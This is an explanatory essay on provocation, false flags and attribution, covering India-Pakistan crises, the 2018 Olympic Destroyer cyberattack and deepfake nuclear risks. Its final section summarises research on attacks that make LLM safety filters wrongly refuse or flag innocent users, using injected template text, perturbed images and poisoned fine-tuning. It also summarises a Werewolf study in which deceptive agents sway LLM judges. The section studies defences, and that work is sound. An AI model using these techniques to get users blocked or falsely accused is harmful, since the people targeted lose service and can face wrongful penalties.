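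Provocation fails with strategic substitutes. A gesture that made B more hawkish would then make A back down, so the extremist would lose on both counts. A pacifist can have an effect in this case by holding a peace rally that shows A will give way, but B then becomes more aggressive and A ends up worse off. With strategic complements, a pacifist has no influence in the model because a pacifist would always send the calming message, so the message carries no information.

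### Why leaders do not ignore the provocation

Two leaders would both do better if they ignored provocations. But each would like the other to be dovish, so each would promise restraint whether or not they meant it. Baliga and Sjöström add that a leader who does not react may look weak at home. They cite Jimmy Carter, who lost the 1980 election partly because of the Iranian hostage crisis.

Suppose B gains 20 in popularity by being hawkish after a provocation. B then responds 80% of the time instead of 60%, and the extremist can turn A hawkish when A's cost of being hawkish is as high as 50, instead of 40. Baliga and Sjöström prove that if the popularity gain is large enough and some technical conditions hold, the leaders can no longer settle on ignoring the extremist.

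Baliga and Sjöström apply their model to South Asia, where A is Pakistan, B is India and the extremist is the ISI. In December 2001 militants attacked the Indian parliament, and India mobilized for war. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, moved troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one, which eased the pressure on militants near Afghanistan. The 2008 Mumbai attacks came when President Asif Ali Zardari wanted better relations with India. Baliga and Sjöström conclude that such attacks are moderately good news about Pakistan's leaders, because an extremist has no need to provoke a conflict that its own government already wants.

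Sending a message through a massacre has a downside for the extremist, but the result still holds as long as that downside is not too large. The result depends more on what the extremist knows. An extremist who does not know how A will react may provoke B and leave A dovish, which is the worst outcome for the extremist. In the model's example, B stays dovish after 40% of provocations, so India's restraint in 2008 is compatible with the model, and one case cannot confirm or refute it.

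### What 200 players did

Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2017), in *Third-party manipulation of conflict*, tested the theory on 200 people in Mexico City. Pairs of players faced payoffs like those above. Each player's cost was private, and each had more reason to choose an action if the other was likely to choose it. In some sessions a third player saw one player's cost and sent both players a public message naming one of the two actions, hawkish or dovish. The third player was either a peacemaker, who earned most when both were dovish, or a provocateur, who wanted one hawkish and the other dovish. Players changed partners and roles between rounds and earned about $14 on average.

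| Third player | Hawkish choices overall | After a hawkish message | After a dovish message |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4% | | |
| Peacemaker | 18.5% | 57% | 15% |
| Provocateur | 33.8% | 46% | 23% |

The last two columns adjust for the players' costs. The 57% comes from very few messages, because inexperienced peacemakers sent only 15 hawkish ones.

Provocateurs sent a hawkish message about half the time, with little regard for the cost they saw. The model predicted that they would send one about 11% of the time, when that cost was in the middle of the range. Their messages therefore revealed nothing about the other player, but players followed them anyway. Evdokimov and Garfagnini suggest that a message works as what Schelling called a focal point, which people follow because they expect others to follow it.

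If so, a provocateur can be effective without inside knowledge. Provocateurs did not raise the overall rate of conflict in the experiment, but only because their dovish messages offset the hawkish ones. Peacemakers roughly halved hawkish choices, although in theory they should have made no difference. This is encouraging for anyone who calls for calm after an attack, but the effect may not last. Players who had already played 13 rounds without a third party stopped responding to peacemakers but still responded to provocateurs.

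### Attacks meant to wreck peace talks

Political scientists call groups that use violence to stop a peace agreement "spoilers". Andrew Kydd and Barbara Walter, in *Sabotaging the Peace* (2002), argue that spoilers succeed by making one side doubt the other's good faith. The side that is attacked cannot tell whether the other side's moderate leader was unable or unwilling to stop the extremists.

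An attack therefore damages trust more when the moderate leader looks strong. Suppose the target thinks there is a 70% chance that the leader is sincere, and that extremists manage to attack 80% of the time under an insincere leader. If they manage it only 20% of the time under a strong, sincere leader, an attack cuts the target's trust from 70% to 37%. If they manage it 70% of the time under a weak, sincere leader, trust falls only to 67%, because the target expected even a sincere leader to fail often. A target that needs to be at least half sure of the leader's sincerity would abandon the talks if the leader looked strong, but continue them if the leader looked weak.

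Kydd and Walter apply this to attacks by the Palestinian group Hamas during the Oslo peace process of the 1990s. Many Israelis thought the Palestinian leader, Yasser Arafat, could have stopped the attacks, so each one counted against him. Baliga and Sjöström conclude nearly the opposite, that Hamas's attacks were a sign that the Palestinian leaders were moderates who wanted peace. An attack could support both conclusions, because the extremists' decision to attack suggests that the leader is moderate, while their success suggests that the leader did not try hard to stop them. Which matters more depends on how well the extremists know the leader and how much control the leader has.

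In July 2011 three bombs exploded in Mumbai shortly before talks between India and Pakistan. Some Indian officials believed the bombers wanted to derail the talks, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *India asks 'who' and 'why' a day after blasts rock Mumbai* (2011). India did not immediately blame anyone, and the two countries' foreign ministers met in Delhi two weeks after the bombing.

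### India's announced trigger

In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 civilians at Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and bombed militant sites there on 7 May, which led to 88 hours of fighting. On 10 May, shortly before the ceasefire, Indian officials said the government would treat any future act of terror on Indian soil as an "act of war" (The Week, *Any future terror act will be considered 'act of war' against India*, 2025). Two days later Prime Minister Narendra Modi said India would not distinguish between the masterminds of terrorism and governments that sponsor it.

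IISS's *India's hardening policies towards terrorism and Pakistan* (2025) takes this to mean that India will assume the Pakistani government is implicated in every attack. India would then no longer have to determine whether that government was involved, which is the hardest part of the decision. After Pahalgam, no other country openly blamed Pakistan, and there was no public evidence of communications between the gunmen and Pakistani officials.

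Supporters of the policy argued that Pakistan had been able to use militants without suffering much for it. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *India's Evolved Convoluted Deterrence* (2025) says that limited strikes had not deterred Pakistan, and describes the new rule as a tripwire backed by heavier punishment. Shivane (2025), writing for an Indian military think tank, wanted a response that India could repeat after any attack, so that sponsors of terrorism would lose more than they gained. The former diplomat Ajay Bisaria said in Newslaundry's *New doctrine, old dangers* (2025) that the rule made explicit what India's strikes in 2016 and 2019 had implied.

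Critics replied that the rule lets militants trigger a military response. An analyst interviewed in Rediff's *'4 Terrorists Can't Take India To War'* (2025) pointed out that no country can guard every village and tourist site, so some attacks will always succeed. The Caravan's *Naming Terror* objected that any cross-border militant could now start a major military exchange.

An example shows why both arguments have merit. Suppose that Pakistani agencies sponsor five of ten attacks, and militants carry out the other five alone. If India strikes only when it has proof, and finds proof for one sponsored attack in five, it strikes once and never wrongly. If it assumes that Pakistan sponsored every attack, it strikes ten times, and five of the strikes are false alarms. Under this second policy, the sponsor faces certain punishment instead of a one-in-five chance of it, so it has good reason to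 stop. But militants who act alone and want a war can start one with any attack, without forging evidence that Pakistan was behind it.

The rule also gives Pakistan a reason to control militants it does not sponsor. That helps only if Pakistan can control them and if punishment makes its army back down. But IISS found that the 2025 fighting had made the army newly popular and united the country, which looks more like strategic complements than substitutes. Mistakes could also be disastrous. The Carnegie Endowment points out that Pakistan's leaders may be tempted to use nuclear weapons to avert a looming defeat.

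In Baliga and Sjöström's model, an announcement like Modi's acts like the popularity reward for a hawkish response. It makes inaction more embarrassing. This may deter a government that fears retaliation, but it also makes provocation more effective for an extremist who wants retaliation.

### India's response to later attacks

On 10 November 2025 a car exploded near the Red Fort in Delhi and killed at least 13 people. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the government called it a "terrorist incident" two days later but did not mention Pakistan. India had alleged cross-border links one day after the Pahalgam attack, according to eNCA's *What we know about deadly Delhi car blast*. Ajai Sahni, who runs a website that tracks attacks in South Asia, said in Al Jazeera's *No blame* (2025) that the government had "painted itself into a corner", because naming Pakistan would create an expectation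 of war.

There was some reason to suspect a Pakistani connection. CSIS's *Understanding the Red Fort Attack in New Delhi* reports allegations that Jaish-e-Mohammed, a group founded in Pakistan, was avenging ten relatives of its leader. But The Strategist noted that the bomber and a co-conspirator were from Kashmir. Analysts quoted in Dutta's *India holding back on blaming Pakistan for Delhi blast* (2025) thought the international reaction to India's May strikes had made India wary of blaming Pakistan. eNCA added that India wanted a trade deal with the United States. The Caravan's *Why Modi did not go on a Pakistan-bashing spree* rejected the idea that India's silence about Pakistan was restraint.

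In the summer of 2026, militants killed three people in two attacks in Kashmir within ten days, according to Hindustan Times' *3 dead in 10 days* (2026). On 11 November, gunmen wounded three paramilitary police at a checkpoint, Hindustan Times' *3 CRPF men injured as terrorists open fire at checkpost* (2026) reported. Indian forces surrounded villages and killed a militant within a week, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *Indian troops kill a militant after siege of villages in southern Kashmir* (2026). India does not appear to have struck Pakistan after any of these attacks.

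| Attack | People killed | Indian military action against Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Mumbai, November 2008 | 171 | None |
| Uri, September 2016 | 19 | Ground raids |
| Pulwama, February 2019 | 40 | Air strike |
| Pahalgam, April 2025 | 26 | Air and missile strikes |
| Delhi, November 2025 | At least 13 | None |
| Kashmir, summer 2026 | 3 | None known |
| Kashmir, November 2026 | None reported, 3 wounded | None known |

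Since 2016 India has used force after the three deadliest attacks in the table and not after the smaller ones. A militant could infer that an attack needs to kill about twenty people to start a war, and a sponsor could infer that smaller attacks are fairly safe. Seven cases are too few to establish such a rule, especially since India did not publicly blame Pakistan for the Delhi bombing. But lack of attribution cannot explain India's restraint in every case, since in November 2026 unnamed sources linked the checkpoint attack to a Lashkar-e-Taiba commander, according to Prokerala's *Terrorist involved in Nov 11 Kulgam attack on CRPF men, killed* (2026).

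India has not withdrawn the threat. In October 2026 an Indian diplomat told a United Nations committee that any terrorist attack would get "a fitting response", according to Prokerala's *'We will not bow to nuclear blackmail'* (2026). Days later Defence Minister Rajnath Singh promised a stronger response to the next attack from Pakistan, according to The New Indian Express' *Any future terror attack from Pakistan will draw stronger response* (2026).

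India's government can still hold back because it decides case by case whether to blame Pakistan. This makes it harder for a lone militant to start a war, but it also gives sponsors a reason to hide their role again. An Indian official told Nanjappa (2026), in *Operation Sindoor effect*, that Pakistan now recruits inside India and runs its handlers through other groups to conceal its involvement. The claim comes from one side of the dispute, but a sponsor would have good reason to act this way if India still waits for proof.

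## The 2018 Olympics cyberattack and forged evidence of guilt

The man who phoned President Zardari in 2008 pretended to be an Indian minister. Ten years later, hackers attacked the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, with a program that contained planted evidence pointing to North Korea.

The attackers struck on 9 February 2018, the day of the opening ceremony. Their program, known as Olympic Destroyer, shut down display monitors and Wi-Fi and took the official website offline, so some visitors could not print their tickets, according to Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* (2018). It also stopped ski gates and lifts at several resorts. The organizers restored their systems within hours, according to *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, a case summary from CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research center.

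### A fingerprint that matched too well

Within days, different research teams had blamed Russia, China and North Korea. The most striking clue pointed to North Korea. Programs often carry a trace of the software tools that built them, which can work like a fingerprint. In Olympic Destroyer, this trace exactly matched earlier programs by Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea, and nothing else that Kaspersky, a Russian security company, had on file.

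Kaspersky's analysts found the match four days after the attack but did not announce it. Securelist's *The devil's in the Rich header*, the company's technical account, says the match seemed "too good to be true". The motive and some of the methods also did not fit Lazarus, so the analysts compared the trace with the rest of the program. The trace listed old tools, but the program contained parts that only newer tools could have produced. Someone had copied the trace from a Lazarus program. The analysts also found a second version of Olympic Destroyer with a genuine trace, apparently built in a hurry after the attack had begun.

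Proving that the evidence against North Korea was false did not reveal who had forged it. Kaspersky still called that question open in March 2018, although it had noticed some methods that a Russian-speaking group had used before. By then, US intelligence officials were blaming the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, according to SiliconANGLE's *US intelligence officials point finger at Russia over Olympic hacking* (2018). They said the hackers had also used North Korean internet addresses.

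In October 2020 a US grand jury indicted six GRU officers over this attack and several others. The charges are accusations, and the law presumes the officers innocent. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive Malware* (2020) links the attack to the ban that kept Russian athletes from competing under their own flag after a doping scandal. In *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020), the British government considered it at least 95% likely that the same GRU unit was responsible, and said that the unit had also posed as Chinese hackers. Demers said in *Remarks By Assistant Attorney General For National Security John C. Demers* that the attempt to pin the attack on North Korea had failed.

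### A defender with several suspects

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) cites the Olympics attack as an example for its model of a defender who is unsure whom to blame. In the model, at most one of several states gets an opportunity to attack, and it decides whether to take it. The defender then sees a noisy signal, such as where the servers are or how the code is written, and chooses whether to retaliate and against whom.

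An attacker gains some amount *x* by striking and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. The defender gains *y* by retaliating against the guilty party and loses 1 − *y* by retaliating against an innocent one. If *β* is the probability that a suspect is guilty, retaliation is worthwhile when

*β* > 1 − *y*.

A defender with a *y* of 0.25 has to be more than 75% sure.

The defender can make three kinds of error. Baliga and colleagues use "false alarm" only for seeing an attack that never happened. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt to break into its voter database, but the party's Michigan branch had hired the hackers to run a test. A detection failure means missing a real attack, as Iran did for more than a year while the Stuxnet worm damaged its centrifuges. Misidentification means blaming the wrong party. In 1998 US investigators blamed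 Iraq for intrusions into military computers that three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel had carried out. The government sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from.

### The same clue against two states

The defender works out *β* with Bayes' rule:

*β* = (chance that the suspect attacked × chance of the signal if it did) / (overall chance of the signal).

The first term is what the defender believed before it saw the signal, so it depends on the suspect's reputation.

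Suppose the defender knows that someone has attacked it. Based on past behavior, it thinks there is a 40% chance that State A did it, a 30% chance that State C did, and a 5% chance that State B, which it trusts, did. A clue pointing to a particular state turns up in 60% of that state's attacks and in 10% of attacks by anyone else. State C is guilty and can forge a clue against either A or B.

| Suspect | Chance of guilt before the clue | After a clue against A | After a clue against B |
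|---|---|---|---|
| State A (distrusted) | 40% | **80%** | 32% |
| State B (trusted) | 5% | 2% | **24%** |
| State C (the forger) | 30% | 10% | 24% |
| Others | 25% | 8% | 20% |

The forged clue against A puts the probability of A's guilt at 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.06), or 80%. The defender needs only 75% to retaliate, so it attacks the wrong state. An equally good forgery against B puts the probability of B's guilt at only 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.095), or 24%, so the defender does nothing. Framing A also does more to clear C, whose probability of guilt falls to 10% instead of 24%. The most suspected state is therefore the best one to imitate, whether the forger wants to escape blame or start a conflict.

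Baliga and colleagues similarly prove that an attacker that wants to escape blame will, other things being equal, more often imitate states that are more aggressive or easier to detect, identify or copy. Ease of identification matters because a forged trace is more convincing if the framed state's real attacks usually leave the same kind of trace. If A's own attacks carried the clue 90% of the time, the forgery would raise the probability that A was guilty to 86%. North Korea's record, which included the hack of Sony Pictures, made it attractive to imitate.

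But a forgery becomes less convincing the more often attackers use it. If they frame A so often that the clue turns up in 20% of attacks by other states, finding the clue raises the probability that A is guilty to only 67%, and the defender holds back. A can then carry out real attacks and say that someone framed it. China may have benefited from this. In 2009 researchers traced a large spying operation called GhostNet to computers in China, but could not rule out that another state was operating from there. The US government seemed very reluctant to retaliate, and Baliga and colleagues think concern about false flags was a key reason.

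### Hiding behind a busier attacker

An attacker can benefit from another state's bad reputation without forging anything. Suppose A and C are the only suspects and all the clues are genuine. With the percentages above, a clue against C makes the defender more than 75% sure that C is guilty only if C attacks more than half as often as A. So C can make 5 attacks a year without facing retaliation if A makes 10, and 15 if A makes 30.

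Aggression by one attacker therefore encourages the others, even though none of them gains directly from another's attacks. Their attacks are strategic complements, like the leaders' actions in Baliga and Sjöström's model of provocation, but they are linked by blame instead of fear. The effect is limited because suspicion depends on each state's share of the attacks. If C increases its attacks much faster than A does, C becomes the main suspect.

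In 2018 the US Department of Defense said it would focus on China and Russia. In MIT News' *A better kind of cybersecurity strategy*, Alexander Wolitzky objects that if a defender's first instinct is always to retaliate against those two, North Korea and Iran can attack with impunity. He and his co-authors would focus on the adversaries that are easiest to deter, either because their attacks are easy to attribute or because they have a lot to lose from retaliation. If those states attacked less, the rest would have fewer attackers to hide behind.

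### When better evidence weakens deterrence

Some improvements in evidence always strengthen deterrence in the model. If the defender gets fewer false alarms, each remaining signal is more credible, and the defender is more willing to act on it. Detecting more attacks also helps, provided the defender can identify who made the newly detected attacks as reliably as it can for those it already detected.

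Better detection can backfire if the newly detected attacks are hard to attribute. In one of the paper's examples, Iran retaliates against Israel or Saudi Arabia only if it is more than 75% sure which country attacked. At first it misses a third of each country's attacks, but anything that looks like a Saudi attack is one. Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones look Saudi. An apparently Saudi attack is now Saudi only 38% of the time, so Iran stops retaliating for it, and Saudi Arabia starts attacking at every opportunity. Some of those attacks look Israeli, so the chance that an apparently Israeli attack is Israeli falls from 76% to 62%. Iran then stops retaliating against Israel as well, and Israel also starts attacking at every opportunity.

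Greater certainty can also do harm. In another example, the United States faces only North Korea and retaliates if it thinks an attack is more likely than not. The United States then discovers a piece of code that only North Korea uses, and can find this code in a quarter of North Korean attacks.

| | Before the discovery | After the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that leave proof | 0% | 25% |
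| Attacks that leave only a suspicious signal | 75% | 50% |
| Attacks the United States misses | 25% | 25% |
| Retaliation after a suspicious signal | 67% | 33% |
| Retaliation after proof | | 100% |
| How often North Korea attacks when it can | 25% | 33% |

The suspicious signal also appears a quarter of the time when nobody has attacked. When proof is sometimes available, a suspicious signal without it makes North Korea's guilt less likely. If North Korea still attacked only 25% of the time, such a signal would mean a real attack just 40% of the time, and the United States would ignore it. The United States would then retaliate only when it had proof, which would be after one attack in four. That wouldn't deter North Korea, which in this example gains a third as much from an attack as it would lose from retaliation. North Korea therefore attacks more often.

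These results assume that attackers know how good the defender's evidence is. Baliga and colleagues point out that a defender who improves its evidence without the attackers' knowledge can only gain, because it retaliates more accurately and the attackers do not adapt.

Adding a milder form of retaliation can also weaken deterrence, because an unsure defender may use the milder form when it would otherwise have retaliated more harshly. The small replies that Sacks proposes for Taiwan avoid this problem only if they replace inaction rather than a stronger response.

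### Firm when sure, patient when not

A government that decides how to respond only after an attack has no reason to consider deterrence, since the attack has already happened. It can deter more by committing to a response in advance, for example through military doctrine. Baliga and colleagues prove that under the best commitment, no attacker strikes more often than without commitment, and the defender retaliates more after at least some signals.

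A defender that commits to a retaliation policy may need to retaliate less after some signals than it would without a commitment. In the paper's example, a defender without a commitment retaliates half the time after a strong signal and half the time after an ambiguous one, and the attacker strikes whenever it can. The best commitment is to retaliate 75% of the time after the strong signal and never after the ambiguous one. An attacker with little to gain then stays away. Because attacks are rarer, the chance that an ambiguous signal reflects a real attack falls from 50% to 25%, so retaliating after one is a worse idea than before.

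In *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky use this to advise the United States to commit itself to retaliating more aggressively than it otherwise would when an attack is clearly attributable, and less aggressively when the evidence is especially ambiguous. They warn against being tougher regardless of the evidence. One such proposal would hold governments responsible for every cyberattack from their territory, which would let an attacker provoke retaliation against a country by using computers there.

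Attackers could respond to this advice by keeping the evidence ambiguous, much as a bank customer keeps deposits below $10,000. A group of US senators complained to the president that the lack of clear consequences for cyberattacks was an "open invitation" to continue them.

Suppose an attacker loses 100 if the defender retaliates and 20 if it covers its tracks. If the defender never retaliates on ambiguous evidence, covering its tracks reduces the attacker's loss from 100 to 20. If the defender instead always strikes the leading suspect, and is right 40% of the time, an attacker that covers its tracks loses 60 on average. That is still less than 100, so it still covers its tracks. The tougher policy deters attackers that would gain between 20 and 60, but three in five of the strikes hit an innocent state, and some of those states may strike back.

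The senators are therefore right that restraint lets some attacks through. This matters less if the evidence improves with time, as it did after the Olympics. US officials blamed the GRU about two weeks after the attack, and prosecutors named individual officers less than three years later. A defender that can wait does not have to choose at once between striking a suspect who may be innocent and leaving the attack unanswered.

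### Catalytic war

A government that fears a nuclear attack may have only minutes to decide how to respond. During the Cold War, strategists worried that a third country could exploit this. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn discussed the danger of "catalytic war", a war between the two main powers that a third party starts on purpose. For example, a small nuclear power might fire a missile from a submarine and let the victim blame its main enemy. Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* also applies the term to provocation by non-state groups.

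The advice to hold back when evidence is ambiguous works better against an attacker that wants to start a war than against one that only wants to escape blame. The second succeeds if the defender cannot decide whom to punish, but the first needs the defender to be sure enough to strike the wrong country. Sandeep Baliga says in Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018) that anyone who wanted a war between the United States and China would have every reason to stage a hack that looked Chinese. Such a war would be easy to provoke if the United States automatically retaliated against China.

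### Forged warnings, real and imagined

In 2016, a website called AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defense minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, responded with a nuclear threat, writing on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defense ministry then said the report was fictitious. As in the Zardari hoax, the person deceived had not checked with the supposed source of the threat.

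In October 2022 Russia claimed that Ukraine was about to set off a "dirty bomb", a device that spreads radioactive material. *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat* (Drollette, 2026) summarizes Polina Sinovets's argument that Vladimir Putin spread this false story to justify a possible nuclear strike, and so intimidate Ukraine and its allies while Russian troops withdrew from Kherson. The episode shows that a nuclear power may invent a threat as well as be deceived by one, though it was not catalytic war because Russia was already fighting Ukraine.

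The Lowy Institute's *Deepfakes and nuclear weapons* describes two deceptions from 2025 that involved AI. Someone used AI to imitate US Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice and seek information from officials, and AI-generated falsehoods circulated during the May fighting between India and Pakistan. Neither deception is known to have caused a nuclear alert.

Everything beyond this is so far hypothetical. Drollette introduces three scenarios by the analyst Herbert Lin in which AI-generated material distorts leaders' perceptions, contaminates intelligence or confuses the signals that nuclear powers send each other. Lin argues in Stanford FSI's *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation* that language models let more people do this because they require so little expertise. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, warned in June 2025 that military AI could give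 leaders less time to decide and that adversaries could corrupt the systems that assess threats.

Keeping a human in charge of nuclear decisions is not enough protection against a forged video or voice, because the forgery works by deceiving people, as the 2016 story did. This danger remains even if leaders are unlikely to hand those decisions to AI, as AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues.

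A fake video probably could not pass for a missile attack by itself, since governments watch for missiles with satellites and radar, but it could make leaders more likely to believe a faulty sensor. Suppose a warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives a mistaken alert on one day in a thousand. If leaders think the chance of an attack that day is one in a million, an alert raises it to only about 0.1%. If forged reports have already persuaded them that the chance is one in a thousand, the same alert raises it to about 50%.

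### Checking the evidence and calling the other side

In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve more than five and knew the system was new, so he did not report an attack. Messmer (2025) recounts in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that the system had mistaken sunlight passing through clouds for missiles. Although nobody had forged this signal, Petrov reasoned much like the Kaspersky analysts, who also asked whether a striking piece of evidence fitted with everything else they knew.

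Independent evidence can make such a check much stronger. In the earlier example, the forged clue made the defender 80% sure that A was guilty. Suppose the defender looks for a second, unrelated clue that is as common in A's attacks and as rare in others' as the first. If the defender finds it, the probability that A is guilty rises to 96%. If not, the probability falls to 64% and the defender holds back. This works only if the forger has not planted both clues. Copies of one fake video count as a single piece of evidence, even if they arrive through many channels.

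AI could also help here. NTI (2025) says new technology could increase confidence in warnings but could also create new routes to nuclear escalation. Messmer thinks faster analysis could give leaders more time to decide, but that an AI system could also raise false alarms nobody can explain, especially because there is so little data from real nuclear crises to train it on.

A government can also ask the suspect directly, but a denial reveals little because guilty and innocent governments would both deny an attack. Baliga and colleagues suggest that a defender may sometimes learn more by asking a suspect about the other suspects. A call can also establish whether a threat is real, as it would have in the Zardari hoax. An impostor with a cloned voice will find it harder to get through on an established hotline between people who know each other.

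Hotlines have improved since the Cold War and now include direct lines for cyber and space incidents, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations*. But they still fail if one side hesitates to respond, or if the person who answers has no authority to speak for the government. So governments have to decide who may use the line, and build some trust between those people, before a crisis starts.

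## Language models turned against innocent users and players

AI services screen requests with programs called safety filters or guardrails, which are often language models themselves. The filter labels each request safe or unsafe, and the service refuses the unsafe ones. A filter usually has only the text or image to go on, whereas a leader who receives a suspicious threat can call the other government and ask about it. Most research on these filters concerns missed attacks, in which someone gets a harmful request through, but a third party can also make a filter reject an innocent user's harmless requests.

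### Thirty characters that blocked a user

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this on the filters of the time. In their main experiment, the attacker, who cannot break into the service, changes the user's prompt template, which is stored text that the user's own software adds to every request. Every later request then includes a few words the user did not write, and the filter judges the whole text.

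The harmless requests ranged from general questions to programming and mathematics. Adding about 30 characters of English words made Llama Guard 3, a filter published by Meta, reject 97.4% of these requests. Banning a list of toxic words from the added text raised the length needed to about 49 characters, but the filter still rejected 97.6% of requests. Short requests were easier to block than long ones, presumably because the added words made up more of the filter's input.

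To change the template, the attacker has to exploit a flaw in the user's software or persuade the user to install a template from the internet. Someone with that much access could simply crash the software, but using the filter is better for the attacker because the user sees only a refusal, which looks like the service's own decision.

The attack works best if the attacker also has the filter's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any text. Meta publishes the weights for Llama Guard, so an attacker can run a private copy and measure how close any wording comes to the threshold.

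Hiding the weights would have helped only somewhat. When the attacker could submit requests to Llama Guard 3 but not see its weights, text added at the end still blocked 85% of requests. OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose weights are secret, wrongly refused fewer than 16%, and text made for Llama Guard 3 blocked only 0.7% of requests to it. Secrecy does not fully explain GPT-4o's lower rates, because the older GPT-3.5 was just as secret and refused up to 53%. The researchers suggest that models that reason step by step are harder to fool, but this probably does not explain GPT-4o's results, since it does not normally reason at length before it answers. It may have interpreted the requests more accurately.

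Newer versions of Llama Guard were easier to exploit. Text inserted at a random point in the request caused the first version to block 53.5% of requests and the third to block 83.5%. The researchers also tried two existing defenses, one of which randomly alters each request before the filter reads it. Both made the attack less reliable but also made the filter less accurate. In some versions, it caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and rejected more than 10% of harmless ones even without an attack.

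The idea is older than language models. In 2006 Simon Chung and Aloysius Mok described an "allergy attack" on network defenses that write their own blocking rules. Such a defense collects suspicious traffic, looks for a pattern in it, and blocks anything that matches. An attacker can send suspicious traffic that contains pieces of ordinary requests, so that the defense learns to block ordinary users. Zhang, Xiong and Mao found a similar weakness in models that learn from examples. After training on 20 corrupted examples, GPT-3.5 refused 78% of harmless requests containing a particular innocuous phrase, and GPT-4o refused 12.5%.

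### Altered photographs and alarming questions

Attackers can exploit filters that read images without access to the user's software. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026, *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*) altered harmless photographs so slightly that people would be unlikely to notice. An attacker could post such pictures online and wait for people to use them, for example in an image-editing service. On four filters with published weights, the attack succeeded 76% to 86% of the time, even though the attacker did not know what users would ask. The filters rejected almost none of the original photographs.

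The attacker could also choose which violation the filter reported. When the attacker wanted a harmless picture labelled as violent crime, Llama Guard 3 Vision gave it that label about 80% of the time, and getting the filter to report a sex crime was about as easy. Such a label could do more harm than a refusal if the service suspends accounts for serious violations. Simple clean-up of the images did not help much. Compressing them cut the attack's success on one filter from 78% to 71%, and smoothing them cut it to 61%.

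A picture made to trigger one filter triggered another less than 4% of the time. A service could therefore block an image only when two very different filters both reject it. A picture aimed at one filter would then rarely get an innocent user blocked, but more harmful images would get through. If each filter catches 90% of harmful images and their mistakes are unrelated, the share that gets through would rise from 10% to 19%. An attacker who knew both filters might still fool both. The second filter also has to be very different from the first. The text that Zhang, Xiong and Mao made for Llama Guard 3 also caused its predecessor, Llama Guard 2, to block 66% of requests.

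With some filters, an attacker may not need specially made text. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested two text filters on harmful requests, ordinary harmless requests, and harmless requests chosen because they look alarming. Their results imply the following rates.

| Filter | Harmful requests blocked | Alarming but harmless requests blocked | Ordinary harmless requests blocked |
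|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 100% | 78% | 13% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 81% | 10% | 1% |

WildGuard behaves like the defender with a threshold of 7 or 8 in the opening example. It misses very little, but an innocent person who asks about poisons for a detective novel is already close to the threshold, so a forger needs to add only a little to push them over it. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) found the same weakness more widely. Filters rejected harmless text because it superficially resembled harmful text.

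All the filters in these two 2026 studies are open models, and several date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the private filters that the largest AI companies use now.

### Accusations in Werewolf

When several AI agents work together, a model may have to judge one agent's claims about another. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies this with Werewolf, a game in which a few players are secretly wolves and the rest are villagers. The villagers try to identify the wolves and vote them out, while the wolves try to get villagers blamed instead. A wolf who accuses a villager is therefore trying to provoke a false alarm.

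Language models played 200 games, each with two wolves and five players on the village side. Claude Opus 4.6 then marked 1,224 messages in which one player accused another or voiced a suspicion. Its labels matched those of human judges on 96% of a sample.

The team tested 40 versions of open-weight models, ranging in size from 1 billion to 120 billion parameters. Each model read the game so far from the viewpoint of a surviving villager, then rated the accuser and the target from −3 (strongly on the village side) to +3 (strongly on the wolves' side). After reading the accusation, it reported how far each belief had moved, again on a scale from −3 to +3.

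The next table shows the average change in suspicion of the target. The rows that mention trust include milder suspicions as well as direct accusations.

| Message | All 40 open versions | Open models of 30 billion parameters or more | Six closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct accusation by a villager | +0.98 | +0.96 | +0.52 |
| Direct accusation by a wolf | +0.74 | +0.66 | −0.13 |
| From a wolf the model trusted | +0.96 | +1.00 | +0.81 |
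| From a wolf the model distrusted | +0.14 | −0.12 | −0.62 |
| From a villager the model distrusted | +0.33 | +0.10 | −0.46 |

Wolves swayed the open models almost as much as villagers did. When a model trusted the accuser, the shift was about the same for both, at 0.96 for wolves and 0.94 for villagers. When a trusted wolf accused an innocent player, suspicion of that player rose by 0.97, or about one step on the scale.

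When a wolf directly accused someone, suspicion of the wolf also fell, by 0.34 on average. Among the largest open models, it fell by only 0.08. Similarly, in the earlier example of a cyberattack with several suspects, State C made itself look less guilty by framing State A.

It is not foolish to believe a trusted accuser. A villager knows that two of the other six players are wolves, so at the start each has a 33% chance of being one. Suppose villagers' accusations are right half the time, and wolves' accusations are right one time in ten, because a wolf occasionally sacrifices its partner. If the observer is 80% sure that the accuser is a villager, the chance that the target is a wolf becomes

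0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 42%.

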